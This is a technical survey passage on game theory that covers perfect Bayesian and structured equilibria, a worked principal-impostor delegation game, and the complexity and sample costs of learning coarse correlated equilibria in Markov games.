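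David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) tightens consistency in a more general way. Its definition uses policies in which every player "trembles", taking each available action with at least some tiny probability. Every history then has a positive probability, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. In a sequential equilibrium, the policies must still be optimal after every history, and the policies and beliefs together must be the limit of such trembling policies and their beliefs as the trembles shrink to 0. A principal's slip then reveals nothing about its partner, and players with the same information interpret a surprise in the same way. However, one type can tremble far more often than another, so the definition may still permit many beliefs after a surprise.

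### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

A lone agent can plan over its beliefs because its policy does not affect what an observation means. A sensor that is right 85% of the time is equally reliable whatever the agent intends to do with the reading. When types are hidden, what a completed task reveals depends on how impostors behave. Suppose three in ten agents are impostors. A completed task lowers the principal's belief that it faces an impostor from 0.3 to 0 if impostors always sabotage, to about 0.18 if they comply half the time, and not at all if they always comply. How often they comply depends in turn on what the principal will conclude from compliance. Backward induction starts in the final round, where the principal needs a belief, but that belief depends on policies for earlier rounds, which have not yet been calculated.

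Solving for all policies and beliefs at once is hard because both are functions of the history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. According to *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (Vasal, 2018), the complexity of finding an equilibrium this way grows double-exponentially.

The difficulty arises when actions signal private information that will still matter later. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish cases by whose later payoffs the information affects. In the delegation game, the principal loses 50 from a sabotaged final task whoever sabotages it, so the partner's type does not directly affect the principal's payoffs. But it does affect the partner's own payoffs, so the principal wants to know it to predict the partner's actions, and this is enough for signalling to occur. If current private information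 will not affect anyone's later payoffs, there is no signalling, and one can compute the beliefs first and then the policies. This is the case in the version of the delegation game where chance redraws the partner's type before every round.

### Making the public belief the state

In *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) avoid this circularity by solving each round for every belief that might arise, before finding out which beliefs do arise. They use a public belief, the probability distribution over types that an outsider would hold after seeing every action but no types. Every player can compute it because they all see the same actions and know the equilibrium policies. In a structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's policy depends only on this public belief and the player's own current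 type.

The model has finitely many types and actions. Players see their own types and everyone's past actions, know the reward functions and transition probabilities, and do not observe rewards that could reveal another player's type. Types may change over time, but players' types must start out independent and change independently given the actions. Vasal's 2018 paper allows correlated types if they stay fixed. Vasal doubts that the method extends to correlated types that change, because he knows of no summary of the history that avoids an infinite regress of beliefs.

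For fixed types, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Describe each player's behaviour in a round by a prescription σᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ), which gives the probability of each action for every type the player might have. The others can know this prescription without knowing the type.
2. Set the value of the game after its last round to 0 for every player, type and public belief.
3. Move back one round, to round k. For each public belief b, find prescriptions σ such that, for every player i and type tᵢ, σᵢ(· | tᵢ) maximises E[ rᵢ(a, t) + Vᵢ(k + 1, F(b, σ, a), tᵢ) ]. Here Vᵢ is the value already computed for the next round, and F is the public belief that results from b after the joint action a. Record the prescriptions and their values, and repeat until round 1.
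4. Go forward from the prior. In each round, look up the prescriptions for the current public belief, let the players act, update the belief with F, and continue.

The prescription σᵢ is the choice variable in step 3, but it also appears in the belief update F. A player who deviates can change its own action probabilities, but F still uses σ because the other players see only the action, not the policy behind it. For example, an impostor who secretly decides to sabotage more often does not change what the principal infers from a completed task. Step 3 therefore looks for a prescription that is optimal when everyone already expects it, which is a fixed-point problem rather than a simple maximisation.

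Vasal and colleagues prove that the procedure produces perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which no player gains by deviating, even to a strategy that uses the whole history. They also prove that it can generate every structured equilibrium. The computation grows only linearly with the number of rounds, although Vasal makes no claim about how hard each round's fixed-point problem is.

Ouyang and colleagues use a very similar construction, which they call common-information-based perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Their model also assumes independent private states, but it adds a state that everyone sees and noisy public observations of the private states. The public state suits the delegation game, where everyone knows the round and who holds the task. For each round and public belief, they construct a Bayesian game whose common prior is the public belief and whose payoffs are the current rewards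 plus the next round's values. They then look for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of this game and a belief update consistent with it.

The two methods differ in how they update the public belief after a move that had probability 0. Ouyang and colleagues also calculate a "signalling-free" belief, which is what the players could infer if everyone had fixed their actions in advance. After a probability-0 move, the public belief may be anything that the signalling-free belief does not rule out. Vasal and colleagues use a single rule, under which players learn nothing from such a move, so when types are fixed, the belief does not change. They note that other rules would produce other equilibria.

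### Do belief-based equilibria exist?

Every finite game of this kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but players may need to remember more than the public belief to play it. Vasal and colleagues show that policies based on the public belief and the player's current type can achieve any combination of expected rewards that general policies can. This does not prove that an equilibrium in such policies exists, because the belief-based version of one player's policy depends on everyone's original policies. Converting the policies in an equilibrium may therefore produce policies that are not an equilibrium.

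Standard existence proofs require payoffs to vary continuously with policies. This continuity can fail when types are hidden, because Bayes' rule is discontinuous where its denominator reaches 0 and because the value of a later round can jump as the belief changes. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, two agents share a channel on which simultaneous transmissions collide. In the last round, one agent has a packet to send and the other has one with probability 1/2. If the public probability that the first agent has a packet is just below 2/3, both agents transmit whenever they can, and the first agent's expected payoff is 0. At 2/3, the other agent stays silent, and the first agent's expected payoff is 1.

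Ouyang and colleagues proved existence only for games in which players' private information does not affect their own payoffs and their actions do not affect how the private states evolve. In the equilibrium they construct, players ignore their private information. They conjectured that an equilibrium exists throughout their general model. Vasal and colleagues gave a sufficient condition for a solution, but the first period of their own example fails it. *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) then offered a short proof that a solution always exists in the finite-horizon model. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) reports that Ouyang and colleagues' conjecture is false and gives a counterexample in which beliefs and private information are not enough to support an equilibrium.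 Existence is therefore not guaranteed in general. The delegation game, once solved, also shows a problem with Vasal's proof.

Tang and colleagues obtain firmer results by summarising the history in a way that does not depend on the players' policies, for example by counting how often someone has taken an action. They define one condition on the summary that guarantees that Bayesian Nash and sequential equilibria exist. Under a stricter condition, the summary also preserves every payoff combination that those equilibria can produce when players use all their information.

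### The delegation game solved backward

Let q now be the public belief that the partner is an impostor, and suppose q rises to 1 after any sabotage and stays there. Bayes' rule requires this rise if impostors sometimes sabotage in that round and allies never do. If neither type is expected to sabotage, the rise is an assumption. At q = 1 the principal works alone until the end, as it does against a known impostor, so a partner earns nothing after it sabotages. An ally always complies, because sabotage would earn it −1 instead of 1 and then end the collaboration.

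In the final round, play is the same as in the high-stakes round on its own. An impostor sabotages, and the principal delegates when q is below 1/6, works alone when q is above 1/6, and is willing to do either when q is exactly 1/6.

Suppose that q is below 1/6 in the last low-stakes round and that the impostor is certain to comply. A completed task then leaves q unchanged, so the principal delegates the final task and the impostor earns 1 + 20 = 21. Sabotage would earn it 2, so it complies.

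**The last low-stakes round, with q above 1/6.** The impostor can't comply for certain, since q would then stay above 1/6, the principal would work alone in the final round, and the impostor would earn 1 instead of 2. It can't sabotage for certain either, because a completed task would then prove that the partner was an ally, and an impostor could earn 21 by completing it. The impostor must therefore randomise, which is optimal only if both actions earn the same. For this to happen, the principal must randomise in the final round, which it will do only if a completed task brings its belief to exactly 1/6. The formula for q′ with d = 1 gives

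qc / (qc + 1 − q) = 1/6, so c = (1 − q)/(5q).

If the principal then delegates the final task with probability p, the impostor earns 1 + 20p by complying and 2 by sabotaging. The two payoffs are equal when p = 1/20.

At q = 0.3, the impostor complies with probability c = 0.7/1.5 = 7/15. The principal sees a completed task with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/15 = 0.84 and a sabotaged one with probability 0.16, so delegating the last low-stakes task earns it 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 in expectation. Its expected payoff from the final round is 0, because after a completed task its belief falls to 1/6, where delegating and working alone are worth the same, and after sabotage it works alone. If the principal worked alone in the last low-stakes round, its belief would stay at 0.3 and it would earn 0 in both rounds. An ally expects 1 + 10/20 = 1.5 from complying and −1 from sabotage.

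When q is 0.1 or 0.3, both types comply for certain in every low-stakes round before the last. An impostor that reaches the last low-stakes round can expect to earn 21 from there on at q = 0.1 and 2 at q = 0.3. In the round before, it therefore earns at least 1 + 2 = 3 by complying, compared with 2 by sabotaging, and the advantage is larger in earlier rounds. Since both types comply, completed tasks leave the principal's belief unchanged. The principal earns 1 from each of these tasks and would give that up by working alone, with no gain later.

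| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to N − 1 | The impostor complies and the belief stays at 0.1 | The impostor complies and the belief stays at 0.3 |
| Round N (last low-stakes round) | The impostor complies and the belief stays at 0.1 | The impostor complies with probability 7/15; the belief moves to 1/6 after compliance and to 1 after sabotage |
| Final round | The principal delegates, for an expected 4 | After compliance, the principal delegates with probability 1/20; its expected payoff is 0 |
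| Principal's expected total | N + 4 | N − 0.32 |
| Ally's expected total | N + 10 | N + 0.5 |
| Impostor's expected total | N + 20 | N + 1 |

At q = 0.3, a principal with a hundred low-stakes rounds learns nothing from the first 99, because an impostor complies in all of them. If it sometimes sabotaged in those rounds, a completed task would lower the principal's belief that the agent was an impostor, and an impostor that complied would still expect at least 2 from the last low-stakes round onward. Complying would therefore remain strictly better than sabotage. The principal avoids most of the danger in the final round by rarely delegating. An impostor sabotages the high-stakes task in only 0.3 × 7/15 × 1/20 = 0.7% of games, but an ally that has completed every task also gets the final one only 5% of the time.

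The principal can learn from additional low-stakes rounds if its suspicion is higher. In the last low-stakes round, delegation is worth (7 − 12q)/5 when q is above 1/6, so the principal delegates only if q is below 7/12. With two low-stakes rounds left, it starts delegating at any q below 19/24. The minimum share of allies needed for delegation is 5/6 with no low-stakes rounds left, 5/12 with one and 5/24 with two, and it halves with each further round.

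Suppose q = 0.7 and there are two low-stakes rounds. The impostor completes the first task with probability 0.6, and a completed task lowers the belief to 7/12. The principal then delegates the second task with probability 1/2. If it does, the impostor completes that task with probability 1/7. Completion lowers the belief to 1/6, and the principal then delegates the final task with probability 1/20. In each low-stakes round where the impostor holds the task, its expected payoff is 2 from either action. Any low-stakes rounds before these two would again leave the belief unchanged.

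### Beliefs after a surprise, and other equilibria

The assumption that sabotage always raises the belief to 1 is partly a choice, and other choices can produce very different equilibria. Take q = 0.1 and one low-stakes round. Suppose both types would sabotage the low-stakes task if they received it, and the principal would treat its completion as proof that the agent is an impostor. The principal does the low-stakes task itself and then delegates the final one, for an expected payoff of 4. If an ally received the low-stakes task, it would earn −1 + 10 = 9 by sabotaging it and only 1 by completing it, because the principal would not delegate the final task to an agent that completed the first. An impostor would earn 22 by sabotaging the low-stakes task and 1 by completing it.

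This is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium because every policy is optimal given the beliefs, and Bayes' rule does not apply when an agent complies, since neither type was expected to. It is also a sequential equilibrium, because impostors might comply by mistake far more often than allies. Yet the principal earns 1 less than in the equilibrium where both types comply.

Further restrictions on beliefs can exclude such cases. The intuitive criterion, which Vasal and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own rule, gives probability 0 to types that could not gain from the surprise move under any reasonable response to it. In the perverse equilibrium, an impostor could earn at most 21 by completing the low-stakes task, less than the 22 it gets from sabotage, while an ally could earn 11 instead of 9. The principal should infer from a completed task that its partner is an ally, so the equilibrium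 fails. In the equilibrium where both types comply, only an impostor could gain from sabotage, so the criterion supports raising the probability of an impostor to 1 after sabotage. The criterion is less helpful at q = 0.3 with several low-stakes rounds. An ally there expects so little from the final round that it too could gain from early sabotage if the principal took this as a sign of an ally.

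A smaller rise in suspicion is sometimes enough to deter the impostor. At q = 0.1, any belief above 1/6 after an unexpected sabotage works. At q = 0.3, in the next-to-last low-stakes round, a belief of 1/2 is too low because the principal would delegate again, and the impostor could sabotage both tasks for a total of 4, compared with 3 from complying. To deter the impostor in that round, the belief must be at least 7/12.

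Under Vasal and colleagues' rule that a surprise leaves the belief unchanged, the delegation game has no structured equilibrium at q = 0.1. Suppose first that the ally complies in the last low-stakes round. If the impostor is also certain to comply, a surprise sabotage leaves the belief at 0.1 and the principal still delegates the final task, so the impostor prefers to sabotage and get 22 instead of 21. If the impostor sabotages with any positive probability, Bayes' rule raises the belief after sabotage to 1, so the impostor prefers to comply and get 21 instead of 2. There is no structured equilibrium in which the ally sabotages either. If compliance leads to delegation, the ally strictly prefers to comply. If delegation is certain only after sabotage, the impostor always sabotages, so compliance would identify an ally and the principal would delegate after it too.

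If the partner's type also includes whether it holds a task, the game fits Vasal's model and is a counterexample to his 2020 conclusion that step 3 always has a solution under this rule. In his proof, he requires every action to have at least a small probability ε, finds an equilibrium of the altered game, and lets ε shrink to 0. If we do this for the partner's low-stakes action at q = 0.1, the ally sabotages with probability ε and the impostor with probability 1.8ε. The belief after sabotage is then 1/6, and the principal delegates the final task with probability 19/20, which makes the impostor indifferent. The limit is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but the belief after sabotage is still 1/6, which violates the rule that it should remain at 0.1.

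A game can also have multiple equilibria that don't depend on unusual beliefs after unexpected moves. Vasal and colleagues study two players who each decide, in each of two periods, whether to contribute to a public good. Each player receives 1 in a period if anyone contributes. Each player's cost of contributing is private, and is 1.2 with probability 0.1 and 0.2 otherwise. In one equilibrium, player 2 contributes in the first period exactly when its cost is low, which reveals its type, and player 1 does not contribute in that period, whatever its cost. A second equilibrium reverses the roles. In a third, each low-cost player contributes in the first period with probability about 0.74. If player 1 follows the first equilibrium and player 2 follows the second, neither contributes in the first period, although a low-cost player could have gained 0.8 by contributing then.

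## Which equilibria can agents reach by learning, and at what cost?

The definition of equilibrium does not specify how agents find one, or how they all settle on the same one, as the players in the public-good example need to. The difficulty depends on how the players' interests are related and on which kind of equilibrium they look for. The clearest answers are for stochastic games without private types.

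### Two players with opposed interests

A one-shot zero-sum game between two players has a single value, which is the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee itself by randomising. Linear programming, a fast and standard optimisation method, finds this value. Shapley extended the idea to games with many states. Start with any guess V(s) for the value of each state. In each state, set up a one-shot game in which actions a and b give player 1

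r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of this one-shot game becomes the new guess for V(s), and the procedure repeats.

The procedure works because changing every payoff in a one-shot zero-sum game by at most ε changes the game's value by at most ε. Two sets of guesses that differ by at most d therefore produce new guesses that differ by at most γd. An operation that shrinks distances like this is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same final values from any starting point. Suppose a pursuer and an evader each choose left or right. If they choose the same side, the pursuer earns 1 and the game ends. Otherwise they play again, with γ = 0.9. Both should randomise evenly, so the game's value to the pursuer satisfies V = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9V, which gives about 0.909. Starting from a guess of 0, the procedure produces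 0.5, 0.725 and 0.826, and the error falls by more than half at each step.

Shapley's procedure requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. Minimax-Q, the method Littman tested on his soccer game, estimates the same values from play. It stores a number Q(s, a, b) for each state and joint action. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it sets

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α (r + γV(s′)),

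where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and V(s′) is the value of the one-shot game whose payoffs are the numbers Q(s′, ·, ·). Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each of the agent's own actions and takes the largest. The estimates converge to the equilibrium values if the players keep trying every joint action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

The public-good problem also does not arise in zero-sum games. If the two players take their policies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium with the same value.

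### What goes wrong with general rewards

When players' interests are not opposed, a small change in one player's payoffs can cause a large change in another's. Suppose a principal earns x if it delegates a task and 0 if it works alone, and the partner earns 10 whenever it gets the task. If x is 0.01, the principal delegates and the partner earns 10. If x is −0.01, the principal works alone and the partner earns 0. A change of 0.02 in x changes the partner's equilibrium payoff by 10, so the contraction argument fails. A one-shot game may also have several equilibria with different payoffs, in which case Shapley's procedure has no single value to use when it computes the values of other states.

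Finding a Nash equilibrium can be computationally hard even in a one-shot game. For general games with two or more players, the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists and is easy to check but may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of separate lines. A short program gives the neighbours of any point, and the task is to start at one end of a line and find another end. The line must end somewhere, but it may be too long to follow in practice. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. "Fast" means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for PPAD-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

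*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) reports that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players in the worst case, even if each player has only two actions and the game lasts one step.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Most work on learning in general games therefore aims for a weaker solution. In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, they can coordinate through a shared random signal that recommends an action to each player, and no player would gain by deviating after seeing its own recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) requires only that no player would gain by committing to a different policy before seeing any recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE.

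Two agents again each send A or B and score 1 if the symbols match, but now either may also stay silent, in which case both score 0. A signal recommends A to both agents 45% of the time and B to both 45% of the time. In the remaining 10%, it recommends silence to the first agent and A to the second. The first agent scores 0.9 on average by following the signal, and at most 0.55 by committing in advance to one action, so this is a CCE. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because when the first agent is told to stay silent, it knows the second will send A and would score higher by sending A too.

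Agents that repeatedly play a one-shot game can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) without a mediator, by learning from their own payoffs. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight, given what the others did. A no-regret algorithm makes average regret approach 0 over time. If every player uses one, the record of their joint play approaches the set of CCEs. Many no-regret algorithms are fast, and some, called bandit algorithms, need only the payoff of the action taken. One bandit algorithm has a total regret of order √(TB) after T rounds with B actions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

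### Policies that stay the same over time

Coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) are not always as easy to find in stochastic games. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved that the difficulty depends on the kind of policy. A Markov policy depends on the current state and perhaps on the time, but not on the rest of the history. It is stationary if it does not depend on the time either. The paper showed that computing a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard even with two players, a discount factor of ½, and a fixed error tolerance.

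The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player acts in each state. That player has nobody to coordinate with, so a CCE is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. The game in the proof imitates an electronic circuit. A few states represent each gate, and the probability that a player chooses action 1 in a state represents the signal on a wire. The rewards are set so that a player earns less by choosing probabilities that don't fit the gate. An equilibrium therefore gives consistent signals for the whole circuit, and finding such signals is a known PPAD-complete problem.

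The fixed-tolerance result applies to perfect equilibria, which must hold from every starting state. If the equilibrium must hold only from the game's starting distribution, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness for a tolerance that shrinks as the number of states grows. To show hardness for a fixed tolerance in this case, they assume the conjecture that the circuit problem remains hard even if a small fraction of gates may fail.

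Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, asked whether the hardness comes from players taking turns to control what happens next. They studied games in which both players can affect rewards but only one controls the transitions. The delegation game with a known partner has this structure, because only the principal determines whether the partner receives a task, and the next round follows regardless of what the partner does with it. Farina and colleagues proved that finding a stationary Markov CCE remains PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player. In these games a CCE can involve real coordination, so the proof cannot rely on the hardness of Nash equilibrium the way the turn-based proof did.

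They also trace the hardness to the requirement that players coordinate afresh in each state, using the same rule every time. In games with a single controller, efficient no-regret learning can produce a CCE if a shared random seed selects each player's stationary policy at the start and everyone keeps to it. But the seed links what players do in different states, so the joint policy is not Markov.

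Allowing policies to change with time makes the computation much easier. With discounting, rewards far in the future hardly matter, so we can cut the game off after H = ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps with only a small error. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 steps. Backward induction then finds a CCE of the last step, uses its payoffs to find one for the step before, and so on. Each step is a one-shot problem that linear programming can solve. In a stationary equilibrium, by contrast, today's policy must be optimal given the same policy tomorrow, so there is no last step to start from. The delegation game avoids this problem because its states record the round and play never returns to an earlier one.

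### Learning without listing every joint action

Backward induction requires knowing the game. Agents who don't know it could estimate the result of each joint action in each state and solve the estimated game, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. With ten players and five actions per player, there are 9,765,625 joint actions.

V-learning avoids this by having each agent keep track only of its own actions. It works roughly as follows.

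1. For every state and step, each agent runs a separate bandit algorithm over its own actions and keeps an estimate V of its return from that point on.
2. After acting, the agent adds its reward to its estimate for the next state. It uses the total to update the bandit algorithm and V, with a bonus for states it has rarely visited.
3. After training, the agents construct their final policy from the record. In each state, they pick one of their past visits at random and act as they did then. A shared random seed ensures that they all pick the same visit.

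Training is fully decentralised, and the agents need to communicate only once, to share the seed. *V-Learning* (2021) presents the method as the first to find a CCE in Markov games without a cost that grows with the number of joint actions. Song and colleagues, working at the same time, obtained a bound of order H⁵S·A_max/ε² episodes, where

- H is the number of steps in an episode;
- S is the number of states;
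- A_max is the number of actions of the player who has the most;
- ε is the most that any player could gain by deviating, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

This bound and those below omit constants and logarithmic factors. Song and colleagues' bound for correlated equilibrium is higher, at H⁶S·A_max²/ε². *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games in which each agent's reward depends only on its own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as their total. Its bound has the same form as the CCE bound.

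V-learning's final policy is not Markov, because the past visit chosen at one step affects which visits the agents can choose at the next. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore developed SPoCMAR, an algorithm that outputs a Markov policy. It works backward through the steps of an episode and runs bandit algorithms at each one. It also stores policies that reach different parts of the game, so that agents can return there to collect data. To encourage exploration, it treats rarely reached states as if they gave the maximum reward. The algorithm stops when its latest policy no longer leads to new states.

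The equilibrium that SPoCMAR learns is not perfect. Agents can't learn how to act in states they almost never reach, so an ally that learns this way may keep an absurd plan to sabotage a task it never receives.

| What the agents learn | Access to the game | Data needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| CCE with a history-dependent policy (Song and colleagues) | Playing episodes | H⁵S·A_max/ε² episodes |
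| Markov CCE (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Playing episodes | H¹⁰S³·A_max/ε³ episodes |
| Markov CCE, later algorithms | Playing episodes | H⁶S²·A_max/ε² episodes |
| CCE with Q-FTRL | Simulator | H⁴S·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε² samples |

*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) describes the third bound as the best known at the time for games with finitely many states. The fourth bound is from *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), where m is the number of players and Aᵢ is the number of actions of player i. It applies to learners with a simulator that can generate the next state for any state and joint action they choose. The algorithm, Q-FTRL, combines bandit learning with sampling that concentrates on informative actions. With ten players and five actions each, its bound contains a factor of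 50, while the bound for estimating the whole game contains a factor of 9,765,625. In two-player zero-sum games, Q-FTRL finds a Nash equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with a simulator needs at least about H⁴S·A_max/ε² samples in the worst case. Q-FTRL is therefore optimal for a fixed number of players, up to constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues conjecture that an algorithm can also reach this limit with many players, but the question is open. For agents who learn by playing, *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) derives a lower limit of H³S·A_max/ε² episodes with two players. Each episode contains H steps, so the two limits agree when both are counted in steps. V-learning exceeds them by a factor of H², so the length of the game, more than the number of players, keeps the number of episodes high.

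### Learning with no coordination at all

V-learning still needs the shared seed at the end. No-regret learners in one-shot games don't need one, because their ordinary play approaches a CCE. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that this does not extend to stochastic games. Unless PPAD problems can be solved quickly, no fast algorithm can guarantee low regret to every player of a general two-player game when the players choose Markov policies independently. With three players, this holds for history-dependent policies as well, under a slightly stronger assumption. Both results hold even if the algorithm's designer knows the whole game and controls every player. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players, regardless of computing power.

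The results depend on which policies regret is measured against. In the delegation game with one low-stakes round, suppose that over many episodes the partner completes every task in half of them and sabotages every task in the other half. A principal that always works alone earns 0. No fixed Markov policy would have done better, since on average delegating the first task earns 0 and delegating the last loses 20. But a principal that delegated the first task, and delegated the last only if the partner had completed the first, would have earned ½ × 11 − ½ × 1 = 5 per episode. The principal that works alone therefore has no regret relative to Markov policies, but a regret of 5 per episode relative to policies that use the history. Earlier researchers had found algorithms that achieve low regret of the first kind, but Foster and colleagues require low regret of the second kind.

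Their proof uses the same kind of inference. Independent learning produces a list of joint policies, one for each episode. If the list is short enough to compute quickly, a player could use the early moves of an episode to predict the others' later moves and respond to them. If the player gains nothing by doing this, the others' play must already be close to a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game that Foster and colleagues build into the stochastic game. A fast no-regret algorithm would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly. The result also means that the policies V-learning uses during training cannot guarantee low regret, although the policy it constructs afterwards is a CCE.

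### Treating each type as a separate player

Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, add private types to no-regret learning by replacing each player with a population that contains one member for every type. In each round, chance draws one member from each population to play. With one impostor in ten, the high-stakes delegation round becomes a game with eleven players: a principal, nine allies and an impostor. Each partner has its own policy and learns from the rounds it plays. Hartline and colleagues call this a stochastic game of complete information, but "stochastic" refers only to the random draw. The game has no state that the players' actions could change, and chance redraws the types every round.

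A joint distribution over policies is a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium if no type of any player would gain, on average over the other players' types, by committing to a fixed action. Hartline and colleagues prove that if every member of every population uses a no-regret algorithm, play approaches the set of these equilibria with probability 1. The members don't need to know the distribution of types, because each can learn from its own payoffs. The proof relies on types being drawn independently of the policies in use, so when a combination of policies recurs often, the types that play it appear with the frequencies of the prior.

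For some games, this guarantees a good total outcome as well. Hartline and colleagues consider mechanisms such as auctions, where the seller receives revenue R(a) when the bidders take actions a. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any types t, each player i has a possibly random action aᵢ* such that

Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ; tᵢ) ≥ λ · OPT(t) − μ · R(a) for all actions a,

where OPT(t) is the highest possible total payoff, including the seller's. No-regret learning then achieves at least λ/max(1, μ) of the best total on average. This is about 63% for a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, and 50% for an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays. The result assumes that types are independent and that each player's payoff depends on the actions and its own type only.

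The delegation game has no such guarantee. In the absurd equilibrium where every partner plans to sabotage and the principal always works alone, everyone earns 0 and nobody has any regret.

If allies comply and impostors sabotage, a no-regret principal's average payoff eventually reaches at least 4, the average from always delegating, but it can't reach the 9 that a principal who sees types could get. Regret measures the principal's payoff only against those of fixed actions, and no fixed action treats allies and impostors differently. The principal learns that delegating is worthwhile on average, without learning the type of any partner it meets.

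The comparison also holds the others' behaviour fixed. Suppose a partner plans to complete every low-stakes task until the first round in which the principal works alone, and to sabotage every task after that. A principal that always works alone earns 0. With the partner's behaviour held fixed, delegating every time would have earned 1 in the first round and −1 in each later one, so after two or more rounds the principal has no regret. But if the principal had actually delegated every time, the partner would have completed every task, and the principal would have earned 1 per round.

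In the full delegation game, a partner keeps its type through all N + 1 rounds. Hartline and colleagues' theorem still applies if each complete game counts as one round of learning and each complete policy as one action. But the number of policies grows exponentially with N, and their bound on the learning time grows in proportion to the number of combinations of policies.

### What the coordinating signal may depend on

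In 1993, Françoise Forges listed five versions of correlated equilibrium for Bayesian games. They differ in how the coordinating signal may depend on the players' types. The high-stakes round with one impostor in ten shows how much the choice of version matters.

In Hartline and colleagues' version, the signal is independent of the types, so the principal's action can't depend on whether its partner is an impostor. An impostor must sabotage any task it receives, because complying would leave it with regret. The principal can therefore earn at most 4.

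A looser version, which Hartline and colleagues attribute to Caragiannis and colleagues, allows any joint distribution over types and actions from which no player would gain by deciding in advance to deviate. This includes a mediator who knows the partner's type and tells the principal to delegate only to allies. The principal earns 9 by following this advice, compared with 4 by always delegating, and an impostor that never receives a task can't gain by changing its action.

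Third, the mediator could ask the partner for its type, but this does not help here. If the mediator recommended delegation more often when the partner reported being an ally, an impostor would also report being an ally, because it earns 20 whenever it receives the task. The mediator can get honest answers only by treating both reports alike, so the principal again earns at most 4.

No-regret play approaches Hartline and colleagues' narrower set of equilibria, in which the signal carries no information about types. A result about the looser set may therefore describe outcomes that agents could reach only with a mediator who already knows the types they are trying to learn.

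### Committing to a policy before a hidden type responds

A principal may also be able to announce its policy in advance. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The game is Bayesian if the leader doesn't know the follower's type.

Commitment helps the principal in the delegation game with one low-stakes round and three impostors in ten. The principal commits to delegating the first task, and to delegating the final one with probability p if the partner completes the first and never if it doesn't. An impostor earns 2 by sabotaging the first task and an expected 1 + 20p by completing it. If p is just under 1/20, impostors sabotage the first task, so only allies reach the final round. The principal then earns about 0.7 × (1 + 10/20) − 0.3 = 0.75, compared with 0.68 in the equilibrium found earlier without commitment. The gain comes from keeping the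 expected final reward slightly too small for an impostor to wait for. If p is slightly above 1/20, impostors complete the first task and reach the final round too, and the principal earns only about 0.6.

A principal that doesn't know the share of impostors can treat each commitment as one arm of a bandit and try the arms on a succession of new partners. If each partner responds only to the commitment it is shown, regret compares what the principal earned with what it would have earned from another commitment, and the bandit bound quoted by Daskalakis and colleagues applies. With 21 values of p to compare, a million partners, and payoffs ranging from −49 to 11, the average regret per game is roughly 60 × √(21/1,000,000), or about 0.27, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is still more than the 0.15 difference in payoff between commitments just below and just above 1/20.

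Such a principal learns which commitment earns the most on average from the partners it meets. It may find a good policy without estimating the share of impostors. The guarantee becomes less meaningful if the same partner returns, because an impostor may then accept a loss now to influence which commitment the principal uses later.

### Exploiting another agent's exploration

The usual guarantees for bandit algorithms hold against an opponent that reacts to the learner's earlier choices, but only if the opponent can't see the learner's current random choice before acting. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows what can happen when this condition fails.

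They study two players who each choose a point in a continuous space of actions and want to minimise a cost. Neither player knows its cost function. In each round, player 1 adds a small random step δμ₁ to its current action x₁, where μ₁ is a random direction and δ is the size of the step. It then observes its cost J₁ and updates its action to

x₁ − η(n/δ)J₁μ₁,

where η is a learning rate and n is the number of dimensions. Steps that lead to high costs push the action in the opposite direction more strongly, so on average the action moves toward lower cost. If both players explore independently in this way, they approach the game's only Nash equilibrium. Tang and colleagues' assumptions ensure that there is just one.

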